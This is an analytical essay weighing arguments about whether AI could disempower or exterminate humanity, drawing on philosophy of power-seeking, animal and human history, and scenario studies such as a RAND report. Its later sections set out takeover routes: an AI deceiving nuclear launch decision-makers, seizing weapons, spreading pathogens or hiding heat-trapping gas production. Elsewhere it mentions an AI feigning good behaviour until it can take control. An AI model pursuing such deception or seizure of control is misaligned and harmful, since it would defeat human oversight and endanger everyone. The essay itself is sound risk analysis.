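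Tarsney proves more general results along these lines. He assumes that agents maximize expected utility, meaning they choose whatever scores best on average by their own goals. He concludes that the thesis contains some truth but often predicts little. If each button leads to two outcomes, for instance, neither button offers more power, and the agent's choice depends entirely on what it wants. The exception is an agent that can gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. Such an agent has nothing to lose by taking that power, whatever its goals are, as long as the attempt does little to set those goals back.

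The toy case assumes that every goal is equally likely, but the purpose of training is to make some goals more likely than others. Another philosopher, Gallow, objects that even random desires would only bias an agent towards certain choices, not guarantee them. *The Veto Variable* defends a narrower claim, that people's ability to override a machine is a disadvantage to the machine whatever its goal, but concedes that this shows only an incentive of unknown size and doesn't predict what the machine will do.

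Thorstad mainly objects that writers conflate three claims. The first, that power would help with a wide range of goals, is easy to show. The second, that a wide range of agents would therefore pursue power, is harder to show because agents usually have several goals at once. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. The argument for catastrophe needs the third and strongest claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

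Thorstad accepts that training sometimes instills the wrong goal. Engineers once rewarded a system for the height of the top of a red Lego brick, hoping it would stack the brick on a blue one, but it turned the red brick on its end instead. Another system learned to open chests with keys, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. But Thorstad finds no example of error near the scale the argument needs, and many of the examples involve very simple systems.

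Grace makes the same point with romance. Ruling the universe would presumably help her love life a little, but taking it over would be so difficult that the plan is absurd, and the same is true of nearly everything else people want. A takeover might be easier for AIs than for her, but the argument requires it to be so much easier that an absurd plan becomes the obviously best one.

Tarsney's exception fits this well. The weaker the resistance an AI expects, the more goals make seizing power worthwhile. On this view, the third premise, about motive, partly depends on the fourth, about means, although people often treat them as separate questions. Thorstad shows that the usual arguments don't prove that AIs will seek catastrophic amounts of power, but this leaves open whether they will. His bank example also depends on scruples that a machine may not have.

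### Elephants, calculators and chess players

Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not subdued them. Grace makes the same point about gnats, noting that elephants don't rule them and don't obviously have more control over the environment. If intelligence generally led to dominance, this should be surprising.

The natural reply is that the argument doesn't require more intelligent species always to dominate less intelligent ones. Elephants and gnats hardly compete for anything, and elephants aren't intelligent enough to invent ways of controlling gnats. The argument depends on the human kind of ability, which includes long-range planning, language and invention. This answers the objection, but it leaves the premise about human dominance resting on a single example, because only one living species has that kind of ability to any great degree.

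The calculator objection is that machines have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades without taking over. Russell lists it among arguments that "hardly merit refutation", because arithmetic is one narrow skill. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, makes a subtler argument that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people aren't smarter than chimpanzees, even though people dominate them.

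The calculator example still raises a fair question about which abilities count. Ngo's answer, as AI Impacts quotes it, is the tasks "by which we maintain and exert that control", meaning human control of the world. That seems right, but it makes it harder to show that AI will surpass us, because a machine might exceed every human on every written test and still be poor at winning allies or running a port.

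The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, thinks writers on superintelligence often switch without noticing between two meanings of "intelligence", cognitive ability and the ability to achieve goals in general. He points out that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more electricity. Many machines already run at 15 to 40% of their maximum physical efficiency, so even geniuses could double that efficiency only once or twice.

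People also differ in intelligence, but the most intelligent don't run the world. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, which is an advantage but not dominance. Defenders of the argument usually reply that all humans are so close together on the scale that we can't infer anything from these differences about a machine far above them.

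In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) tests that reply on chess, where ratings measure skill precisely. A beginner might have a rating of 300, an expert has about 2,000, and Magnus Carlsen reached 2,882, the highest rating any person has achieved. Estimates for a perfect player are around 3,600. The gap between a beginner and Carlsen is more than three times the gap between Carlsen and perfection. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating novices to beating the world champion.

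These figures are good evidence against the idea that Einstein and the village idiot are almost equally intelligent. They are less reassuring about how far a machine could surpass the best humans. A gap of about 700 rating points means that the weaker player scores under 2%, so Carlsen would lose nearly every game against the perfect machine. In a contest, a lead that looks small on the scale can be decisive, though it is unclear how closely real conflicts resemble chess. Grace notes that some tasks leave little room for improvement above human level, and that even a superb AI probably couldn't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can.

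### Alice in the Stone Age

A more serious objection is that human power depends on more than individual intelligence. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean because of the accumulated discoveries of millions of other people and the institutions that let them work together.

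If this is right, a machine that matches one human brain would probably have about as much power as Alice had, and a somewhat superhuman machine would still not outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, and Grace notes that adding the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann did not drastically shorten it.

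Vinding argues that modern people differ from chimpanzees mainly because they have symbolic language and technology that improves from one generation to the next. Each was a first step that cannot be repeated, so an AI could improve on human science but could not repeat the move from having no science to having some. He adds that most of the gap with chimpanzees arose between early and modern humans, whose brains had roughly similar potential. He therefore thinks the chimpanzee comparison makes people overrate the chance that a single machine will suddenly move far ahead of everyone else, though he says this does not justify complacency.

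Ngo concedes that one modern person sent back to the Stone Age could not take over the world, however clever they were, because they would lack everything that a modern society provides. But he thinks AI is different because people can copy a system as soon as they have trained it, and the copies can learn from one another, run faster than brains, and coordinate more closely than people do.

Nielsen imagines a million artificial minds, each running a thousand times faster than a human one. Together they would do as much thinking in a day as a billion people, and each would do a year's worth of human thinking about every nine hours. They would be more like a rival society than a rival genius. Laboratory experiments and construction wouldn't speed up to match, and Vinding expects shortages of hardware and energy to slow progress too.

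Grace largely accepts this. She guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing human knowledge and at coordinating, so the point about culture leaves them at least as likely to prevail. She puts more weight on what society allows them to do. Bob's power depends on his right to own things, sign contracts and have people listen to him. AIs would start at a severe disadvantage if they had no such rights and their owners collected their wages.

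Nielsen is less hopeful that people will limit the power they give to machines. People already trust trading algorithms, which helped erase more than a trillion dollars in market value in 36 minutes in 2010. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch its nuclear missiles automatically if its leaders were killed.

The objection seriously weakens the scenario in which a single machine outwits the world, but it has little force against one in which people have let a large population of AIs into every part of the economy. Vinding's point about unrepeatable steps also has little force in the second scenario. One human group can lose control of its affairs to another even when both have language and science, so machines could take control from humans without another advance as large as those.

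Vinding also argues that people can use physics, economics and game theory to understand future machines in a way that chimpanzees will never understand people. That is true and useful, but general understanding doesn't amount to control. Russell says of such a machine that we can no more "just switch it off" than we can beat the Go program AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares. Anyone can learn the rules of Go in an afternoon, but knowing them isn't enough to beat AlphaGo.

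### Gorillas did not design humans

Gorillas had no control over what humans would want, but people choose what data AI systems learn from and what behavior to reward, and they can refuse to release a system they don't like. Carlsmith concedes this point in passing when he compares AGI to aliens on their way to Earth, saying the comparison is far from decisive because "we get to build the aliens in question".

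This is the biggest weakness in the analogy. Because of it, the conflict of interest between gorillas and humans is almost no evidence about whether machines' interests will conflict with ours.

Grace adds a reason for optimism. Older arguments held that a description of human values that left out one ingredient, such as boredom, could produce a nightmare. She compares this omission to a child forgetting the nose when drawing a face from memory. Systems that learn from large numbers of examples nearly always include the nose when they generate faces. If they learn values equally well, the remaining errors might be no larger than the differences between one decent person and another. The economist Robin Hanson likewise expects AIs trained to fit into the human economy to stay within the law and have values not very alien to ours.

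Carlsmith's *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* replies to Hanson that fitting into the economy is not the same as sharing its values. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson assumes too much about the law. Laws against murder restrain people partly because the police are stronger than the murderer, and this might stop being true if AIs held most of the hard power.

The same worry applies to Grace's example of faces. Anyone can see whether a picture of a face has a nose, but nobody can yet look inside a model and check what it values. Its trainers see only its behavior, and they reward what looks good to them. Dog breeders face the same problem and have mostly done well, but no dog has had a reason to feign good behavior until it could take control, as an AI might. Humans design AI, while gorillas did not design humans, but how much this advantage helps depends on how well the designers can check their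 work.

### Bees, plankton and corporations

Humans seem to coexist with most other species and exterminate few of them. People keep bees for honey and pollination, generally avoid jellyfish, and ignore most plankton. A much more capable AI would also have more ways to trade with humans or keep out of their way.

Each of these arrangements has a drawback when humans are the weaker side. Mutual benefit lasts only while the stronger side needs something, and an AI that did everything better than people might need very little from them. Indifference is safe for plankton because few human projects interfere with them, but it has been much less safe for rainforest animals, because people wanted the trees for reasons unrelated to the animals. The number of species at peace with humans is also little evidence of how much control those species have. Bees, for example, benefit from beekeeping, but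 beekeepers decide where the hives go.

Corporations are a closer comparison to artificial general intelligence than any animal is. They command far more knowledge and labor than any individual, and they pursue goals that don't quite match the public's. Grace rewrites the whole case for AI risk with "corporation" in place of "AI" and finds that most of it still seems to apply. Yet corporations have not ended humanity, and few people expect them to. Since the argument would also have predicted catastrophe from corporations, something must be wrong with it.

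In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes Ramez Naam's objection to I. J. Good's feedback loop. Intel used its computers to design better chips, which went into better computers, and there was no intelligence explosion. Growth at companies like Intel slowed as they got larger.

An obvious reply to the comparison between AI and corporations is that corporations consist of people. Employees can refuse orders, leak documents or quit, managers care about their children's future, and a company that killed its customers would go out of business. Grace anticipates this reply and says that if these facts make corporations safe, the argument about AI has to mention them, so that it applies to AI but not to corporations.

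That seems right, but the argument can be repaired by specifying that the dangerous system is one that doesn't need human workers, customers or voters. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same condition for gradual disempowerment. This makes the argument better and narrower. A company that uses a lot of AI but still depends on people doesn't meet the condition, however clever its software is.

### What happened to the gorillas

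Gorillas survive, some of them protected by armed guards, but they have no control over whether their forest stays standing. Russell writes that chimpanzees and other species survive "only because we deign to allow it", though he also mentions species that humans have wiped out.

The analogy therefore points mainly to permanent disempowerment. Ngo writes that humans could lose the ability to create a valuable and worthwhile future. They might still be numerous and well fed. Whether this would be "similar" to extinction depends on the definitions. It would count as an existential catastrophe for anyone who thinks most of the future's value depends on people shaping it, but might not for someone who cares only that the future contains happy lives.

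Tarsney lists three ways in which successful power-seeking might be catastrophic. The loss of power might be a catastrophe in itself. The AI might use its power for an end that ruins everything else, such as turning the solar system into paperclips. Or its best means of staying in power might be to wipe people out or enslave them. Only the first follows at all directly from the comparison with gorillas. The second requires a further claim about the AI's goals, and killing everyone to stay in power requires a reason to see people as a threat and a practical way to do it.

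People might fare worse than gorillas in one respect. Gorillas cannot build a rival to humanity, so humans can leave them alone without risking one. But people who had built one powerful AI could build another with different goals, and the first might try to prevent that.

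## What biology and history show about human dominance

The comparison with gorillas rests on the claims that humans dominate other species and that they do so because of their cognitive abilities. Biologists can measure the first fairly well. The second is a claim about causes, and researchers who study human evolution disagree about which abilities were responsible.

### How dominant humans are

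Total weight is a rough measure of dominance. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) draws on hundreds of studies to estimate the biomass of every major group of organisms, measured as the weight of the carbon in their bodies. Humans account for 0.06 gigatons, livestock for 0.1, and wild mammals, on land and at sea, for 0.007. By these figures, humans make up about 36% of mammal biomass, livestock 60% and wild mammals 4%. Domestic poultry outweigh wild birds about three to one.

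Newer estimates are similar. In 2025 the Weizmann Institute, where Milo works, estimated that wild mammals weigh 60 million tonnes in total, down from about 200 million in 1850, while people and domesticated animals weigh 1.1 billion tonnes. Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025) reports that wild animals made up around half of mammal mass in 1850 and roughly 5% in 2020.

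Wild mammals are hard to count, and researchers disagree about how to estimate their total mass. Santini and colleagues used local population densities to estimate 55 million tonnes for only 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, object that this method implies far more animals than specialists think exist. The dispute hardly affects the comparison with people, since doubling the wild total would still leave it at about a tenth of the mass of all mammals.

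The imbalance is even greater for movement. Milo and colleagues (2025) combined how much animals weigh with how far they travel, and found that humans account for about 40 times as much movement as all wild birds, wild land mammals and land arthropods together.

Humans dominate large land animals, but not all life. They weigh about as much as the world's termites, and they make up 3% of animal biomass and about 0.01% of all biomass, most of which is plants. Weight also isn't the same as control. Livestock outweigh people, but people control them and keep so many of them for food.

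As the argument claims, the fate of gorillas depends largely on humans. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026), a press release from a German natural history institution, reports that fewer than 7,000 Grauer's gorillas remain in the Democratic Republic of Congo, about 60% fewer than some 20 years ago. Mountain gorillas have recovered from fewer than 620 in the 1980s to more than 1,000, with the help of protected parks, law enforcement and vets. Western gorillas are much more numerous, but every gorilla species and subspecies is endangered or critically endangered, according to *Gorilla Numbers*, a page by the gorilla charity Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe. The Ebola virus and hunting for meat have recently killed many of them. Apart from the effects of the virus, people caused both the declines and the recovery, and Senckenberg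 warns that the mountain gorillas' gains could quickly reverse if protection stopped.

### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

If humans were more intelligent than apes in every way, small children should outdo apes on every kind of problem, but if the human advantage lies in learning from other people, children should lead on social problems first. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested these predictions by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. The table gives the percentage of correct responses for the two groups of tasks and for some individual tasks.

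| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Tracking a reward after a hidden move | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| Telling which tools will work | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Seeing what someone is trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |
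| Pointing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

On the physical tasks, chimpanzees did better at using the stick, adding quantities, and following a reward when its container changed places. Children did better on three tasks about causes, such as using a noise to locate a reward. Children also did better on five of the six social tasks, with by far the widest gap in learning from a demonstration.

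Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special social skills rather than more intelligence of every kind. They also mention that the distinctive human skill might instead be understanding causes nobody can see, such as other people's thoughts, since the children also led on tasks about hidden causes.

The results also call for caution because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children would soon surpass them at almost everything, so the test captures only early human abilities. The tasks may also be too coarse to detect differences in general intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, which have much smaller brains than apes, and got largely comparable results. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* makes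 a similar claim about ravens. If the battery can't distinguish macaques from chimpanzees, the tie between chimpanzees and toddlers on the physical tasks is weaker evidence of similar ability than it seems. The gap of 86% to 10% in learning by watching is much harder to attribute to coarse tasks, although the apes did have to learn from a human.

### Knowledge that builds up

Michael Tomasello, a psychologist and one of Herrmann's co-authors, thinks these early social skills matter because they let children learn what the previous generation knew. Each generation then adds a little to that knowledge, which researchers call the ratchet effect. Chimpanzees have traditions too, but *The origins of human cumulative culture* reports no evidence so far that they build on them beyond making three-part tools.

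In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that humans, a tropical species, came to live almost everywhere on land by learning from one another, because nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to survive in even one habitat. The Inuit of the central Canadian Arctic, for example, wore parkas of caribou skin taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They sewed waterproof boots with bone needles that made holes narrower than the thread. Lacking good wood for bows, they made short ones from driftwood, horn or antler and lashed a web of sinew to the back for strength. They also needed lamps, snow houses, harpoons and a great deal of knowledge about ice.

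Two Arctic expeditions suggest how much human survival depends on knowledge learned from others. In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed for the Northwest Passage with two ships and three years of food. Ice trapped them at King William Island, where the Netsilik Inuit have lived for almost a millennium and where the main harbor has a name meaning "lots of fat". Boyd recounts in *Culture* that all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He asked the Netsilik to teach him about skin clothing, seal hunting and dog sleds, and his crew survived.

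The comparison isn't perfectly fair to Franklin. His crew may have had lead poisoning from their tinned food, and 129 people are a lot to feed in a place where the Inuit lived in small groups. But the men had about two years to work out how to survive, and their innate intelligence was no lower than that of the Netsilik.

Communities that lost tools provide a second kind of evidence. The people of Tasmania, cut off from Australia for some 8,000 years, probably lost bone tools, cold-weather clothing, fishing spears and boomerangs, according to Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). Henrich connects the losses to the island's small population, since a skill that few people practice can disappear when they die. Some archaeologists dispute that link.

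The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a clearer case because the dates are known. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older members, and the survivors followed custom by burying the dead with their possessions. For about 40 years the group had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears. They remembered these tools but couldn't make them, and their population fell. Migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back in about 1862, and the population grew again. There is no evidence that anyone's intelligence changed during this time.

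Klotz (2026) estimates in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that the human population 70,000 years ago was perhaps a few hundred thousand. It is now over eight billion, more than ten thousand times larger, although human brains haven't grown in that time.

### The case for individual intelligence

The psychologists John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker explain human dominance mainly by individual reasoning. In Boyd and colleagues' summary of their view, other animals have minds suited to particular problems, while humans can improvise. People reason about cause and effect, so they can invent a trap for an animal they have never seen before, or extract a poison from an unfamiliar plant, and improve either one within a lifetime. Learning from others greatly reduces the effort, because most people needn't discover the poison for themselves.

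This account can explain the story of the explorers. Amundsen could learn from the Netsilik because he was human, and a chimpanzee that spent two winters with them would not have learned to sew a parka. Culture also needs people who invent things and notice which version works better. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, agree that individual intelligence plays a key role, but they think fairly weak intelligence is enough if a whole population applies it over many generations.

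Individual cleverness can sometimes be harmful. One example, from Henrich, is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long leaching and toasting make it safe, but harmful doses can be too small to taste. A clever cook who skipped a step to save time would taste nothing wrong and might poison the family over the years.

The two camps disagree more about how much each ability contributed to human dominance than about which abilities mattered, and the evidence from the Arctic favors the cultural side. The premise about human dominance still holds if "superior cognitive abilities" includes learning from others and passing on the results. An AI that solves hard problems alone therefore has only part of what made humans powerful. It would also have to build on other systems' discoveries and acquire practical knowledge that people have seldom written down, such as how to tell when ice will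 bear a sled.

### The loss of the large mammals

According to Bar-On and colleagues, around half of all land mammal species weighing more than 40 kilograms died out between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago. Ritchie (2021) counts more than 178 lost species. They included mammoths, giant ground sloths and saber-toothed cats.

The timing of the extinctions roughly matches the spread of people around the world. Australia lost most of its largest animals tens of thousands of years ago, after people arrived. The Americas lost theirs much later, and the giant animals of Madagascar and New Zealand disappeared within about the last two thousand years. Africa, where animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors all along, lost comparatively few.

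The rival explanation is climate. In North America and northern Eurasia, many species vanished around the end of the last ice age, when warming changed the vegetation they depended on. People were spreading through North America at about the same time, so the dates alone can't separate the two causes. Archaeologists have found kill sites for only a few of the kinds of animal that disappeared there.

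Defenders of the human explanation reply that earlier ice ages ended without comparable losses, and that New Zealand's giant birds died out within a few centuries of human arrival in a fairly stable climate. The shortage of kill sites isn't decisive either, because large animals breed slowly and light hunting can finish them off. If hunters take 1% more of a herd each year than births replace, the fraction left after 500 years is

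0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007,

or less than one animal in a hundred. No hunter would have seen much change in a lifetime.

Genetic evidence gives some support to the view that humans caused the extinctions. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* uses DNA to estimate the past population sizes of surviving large animals, and associates their declines with the spread of *Homo sapiens* rather than with climate change. This evidence is indirect because it comes from species that did not go extinct. Overall, humans appear to be the main cause on the islands and a major cause elsewhere, though how much climate contributed in the north is still uncertain.

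The amount of wildlife lost is much less certain than the number of species lost. Our World in Data estimates that wild mammal biomass has fallen by roughly 85% over 100,000 years. Bar-On and colleagues start from an estimate of 0.02 gigatons of carbon for wild land mammals before the extinctions, but call their prehuman figures a crude first step. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticizes journalists and campaigners for largely ignoring that warning. The genetic study's highest estimate for large animals is about 3 gigatons, which is 150 times the figure Bar-On and colleagues start from and more than they estimate for all animals alive today.

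### The Neanderthals

The meeting of modern humans and Neanderthals is the closest known case of one intelligent species encountering another. Unlike gorillas and mammoths, Neanderthals were close to humans in cognitive ability. They made tools, used fire and had brains about as large as ours. They disappeared around 40,000 years ago, after sharing Europe with modern humans for thousands of years.

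The Neanderthals' extinction is one of the hardest cases to interpret. Modern humans may have outcompeted Neanderthals for game and shelter because they had better tools, richer language or wider networks of allies. Their wider range is consistent with this explanation. Modern humans had reached the latitude of Moscow by 40,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, while Neanderthals, as Boyd and colleagues note, never spread beyond the temperate parts of southern Eurasia. But Neanderthals seem to have lived in small, scattered and inbred groups, which a run of bad luck could have wiped out even without competitors. Abrupt climate swings and diseases carried by modern humans may also have hurt them.

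Neanderthals didn't vanish completely. Most people with ancestors from outside Africa carry around 2% Neanderthal DNA, so some Neanderthals joined the population that replaced them. There is little direct evidence that modern humans killed them in large numbers. The greater intelligence of modern humans is one of several possible explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance. Even if it is the right one, a slight advantage could have been enough over thousands of years.

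### Hunting, farming and accidents

People killed many of these animals deliberately, but hardly ever to exterminate the species. Whalers wanted oil and meat, and whaling and other hunting cut the biomass of marine mammals to about a fifth of its former level. In Central Africa, according to *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa*, people ate about 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022. That is over half the estimated weight of all the mammals in the region's forests in 2000. Gun hunters there now threaten primates too.

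Farming harms wild animals without anyone targeting them. *Livestock–wildlife interactions* attributes the worldwide decline in biodiversity mainly to changes in land use and other human impacts, and notes that livestock production takes up over a quarter of the Earth's land. Other losses are even further from what people intended. Saber-toothed cats seem to have died out after their large prey became scarce. If people helped kill off that prey, they also helped starve the cats, which they may seldom have hunted.

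Deliberate eradication is rare. The smallpox virus is the best-known success, and it took a worldwide vaccination campaign. People are far more intelligent than rats and have tried for centuries to get rid of them, but rats remain abundant. They breed fast, eat almost anything and live almost everywhere. Humans also have varied diets and live almost everywhere, but they breed slowly. This record gives more support to the fear that AI might ruin people's living conditions while pursuing another goal than to the fear that it would set out to exterminate them. It also suggests that a determined attempt at extermination could fail against a species that is hard to reach.

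Many species have done well under human dominance, at least by weight. Deer and boars now make up almost half the biomass of wild land mammals, according to an estimate reported by Our World in Data. The total weight of mammals is about four times what it was before the great extinctions, and people and livestock account for nearly all of the increase. Chickens are among the most successful birds ever by weight, but few parents would want their descendants to live as chickens do.

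### Whether intelligence lasts

Klotz, of the Stuttgart Media University, argues that people overrate general intelligence because they judge success by what intelligence produces, such as technology. He proposes judging success by how long a lineage lasts. Cyanobacteria have existed for around three billion years, horseshoe crabs for more than 450 million and crocodilians for about 250 million. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years.

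Klotz's second argument is that mass extinctions don't favor clever species. The asteroid that killed off the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago eliminated about 76% of species. The survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to live in burrows or water. Mammals evolved larger brains afterwards, as they spread into the places the dinosaurs had left. Across mass extinctions, the most consistent advantage is a wide geographic range. Klotz also cites a finding that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

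He then describes what he calls the existential risk paradox, that general intelligence seems to be the only survival strategy that produces threats to the species that has it. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop farming and only another 10,000 to build nuclear weapons. He infers that the danger comes from general intelligence itself, so even an AI with the goals its makers intended could be disastrous.

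The figures on persistence compare a single species, *Homo sapiens*, with a whole lineage, the horseshoe crabs, in which many species have come and gone. A like-for-like figure for humans would be the age of the primates or the mammals, which is tens or hundreds of millions of years. Klotz himself points out that looking only at living lineages also introduces survivorship bias, because it leaves out all the simple organisms that died out.

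The mass extinctions aren't evidence about general intelligence either, since no animal had it at the time. Klotz concedes that an advanced enough species might deflect an asteroid, but calls this speculative because nobody has had to do it. If survival depends on range and a varied diet, humans also look fairly well placed, because they occupy a wider range than any other land vertebrate and eat nearly anything, much of which they owe to culture.

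How long a species survives does not measure its power over other species. Horseshoe crabs have existed for 450 million years and outlasted four mass extinctions, but they cannot stop drug companies from collecting them from beaches and drawing their blood to test medicines for contamination. The species argument is about who prevails when two species want different things, and it could be correct even if intelligent species destroy themselves early. An AI that took control from humans would still have prevailed over them even if it destroyed itself a thousand years later.

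Klotz's paradox is more useful than his comparison with crabs because it gives a reason to worry about AI even if machines don't seek power. They could still multiply dangerous inventions faster than anyone learns to handle them. However, his evidence for the paradox comes from only one species, humans, which hasn't yet destroyed itself.

### A single case

Only humans have reached this position, and they combine language, skilled hands, the use of fire, cooperation with strangers and a long childhood, so nobody can isolate what put them there. Elephants and dolphins have large brains but no hands, and octopuses are dexterous but mostly live short and solitary lives. These cases suggest that dominance required several factors together, but they don't show how much each contributed. Evolution can't be repeated to find out, and the Neanderthals, who might have provided a second case, are extinct.

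The human case also provides little evidence of how large an advantage dominance requires, or how long something other than humans would take to achieve it. Humans became dominant over tens of thousands of years, and for most of that time they were fairly rare animals. That pace reflects how slowly people bred, moved and taught one another, and software has none of these limits.

The argument is also weaker in places when applied to software instead of animals. Humans and every animal in the record could feed themselves and reproduce before they met, whereas an AI system depends on people for electricity and chips. Klotz accepts that machines differ from organisms in their energy needs, how they reproduce and perhaps the structure of their intelligence. Fossil evidence cannot show how an AI could overcome its dependence on people, or whether it could do so before anyone stopped it, because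 the answers depend on particular technologies.

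## Scenario studies of whether AI could cause human extinction

Scenario studies examine how close an AI could come to causing human extinction with particular technologies. It is easy to write a scenario in which AI does terrible damage, but much harder to write one in which everyone dies, because people are numerous, adaptable and live almost everywhere. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, notes that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. He thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, a disaster would have to kill 99.99995% of today's eight billion people, and the last of them would probably be the hardest to reach.

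In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) classify scenarios in which AI kills all or almost all humans. They present these as possibilities that people can work to avoid, and hope that publishing them will build support for prevention. The difference between "all" and "almost all" hardly matters for that purpose, but it matters a great deal for extinction risk, because humanity is not extinct if some people survive.

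### From a local failure to extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki divide the route from an AI failure to an existential outcome into stages, which run roughly as follows:

1. An AI system, or somebody using one, sets off a hazardous process.
2. The process has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. Attempts to stop them fail.
5. A civilization-scale catastrophe results.
6. The survivors cannot preserve or restore what they need.
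7. The loss becomes permanent.

Some stages can happen together, and gradual disempowerment can bypass the catastrophe. But each stage needs its own evidence. Suppose an AI-driven failure cuts the power across a region. Telephones stop working, so repair crews can't coordinate, and the delay keeps the telephones down for longer. The region may still have all its engineers and spare parts but be unable to get them where they are needed. Several backup systems may protect it no better than one if they all rely on the same network. None of this shows that the failure would reach other continents, or that people there couldn't send help.

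Sienicki and Sienicki treat the early part of the chain as the best established. AI systems already use tools and carry out long sequences of actions, and research on accidents and on interdependent networks has identified ways failures spread. They caution that some of the network results come from mathematical models and don't describe any actual power grid. They regard several later conditions as open questions, including how much authority people will give to AI and whether safeguards will hold. They are least certain about the last steps, from a severe catastrophe to a permanent loss.

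Recovery from past disasters doesn't guarantee recovery from a worse one. But for the sixth stage to end in extinction, every surviving group has to die out, which is more drastic than failing to rebuild an electricity grid. Even survivors who could no longer have children might still avoid extinction, depending on what medical technology they had left.

### Three ways to kill everyone

The RAND report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) focuses on those last steps. Vermeer wrote it with two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician. They tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", counting only the death of every human as extinction. They assumed that an AI was trying to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and the use of geoengineering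 to heat the planet.

The RAND researchers found three ways in which AI might lead to nuclear war. A government might involve AI in launch decisions, an AI might deceive the people who make them, or it might gain unauthorized control of the weapons. But they found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction", according to passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. Vermeer explains that nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads, too few to target a scattered population directly or to contaminate all the world's usable farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. That asteroid wiped out nearly every large land animal, so the comparison is only partly reassuring, though people can store food and build shelters.

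The conclusion about pathogens was less clear. Vermeer and his colleagues thought that engineered diseases might kill nearly everyone they reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them by other means. The researchers could not rule out extinction by this route, but they did not say whether it was likely. In an article for Scientific American, Vermeer put it a little more strongly, calling pandemics "a plausible extinction threat".

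Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis. In Vermeer's view, ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would leave nowhere habitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but it says AI's role in bringing it about is unclear and doesn't explain why AI would make it much more likely. Somebody would have to hide both the vast production of these gases and the warming, which thermometers around the world would record.

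The report assesses each method separately but acknowledges that a capable attacker might combine them. Nuclear weapons might kill many of the people who had survived a pandemic, for example, and a small remaining population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The finding that nuclear weapons could not cause extinction by themselves therefore leaves open whether they could contribute to it.

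### What the AI would need

According to the RAND report, an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it;
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any one of these were missing, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. The first requirement is less demanding than it sounds, because a person who wanted to end humanity could supply the objective, or an AI might adopt it as a means to another goal, such as eliminating possible rivals.

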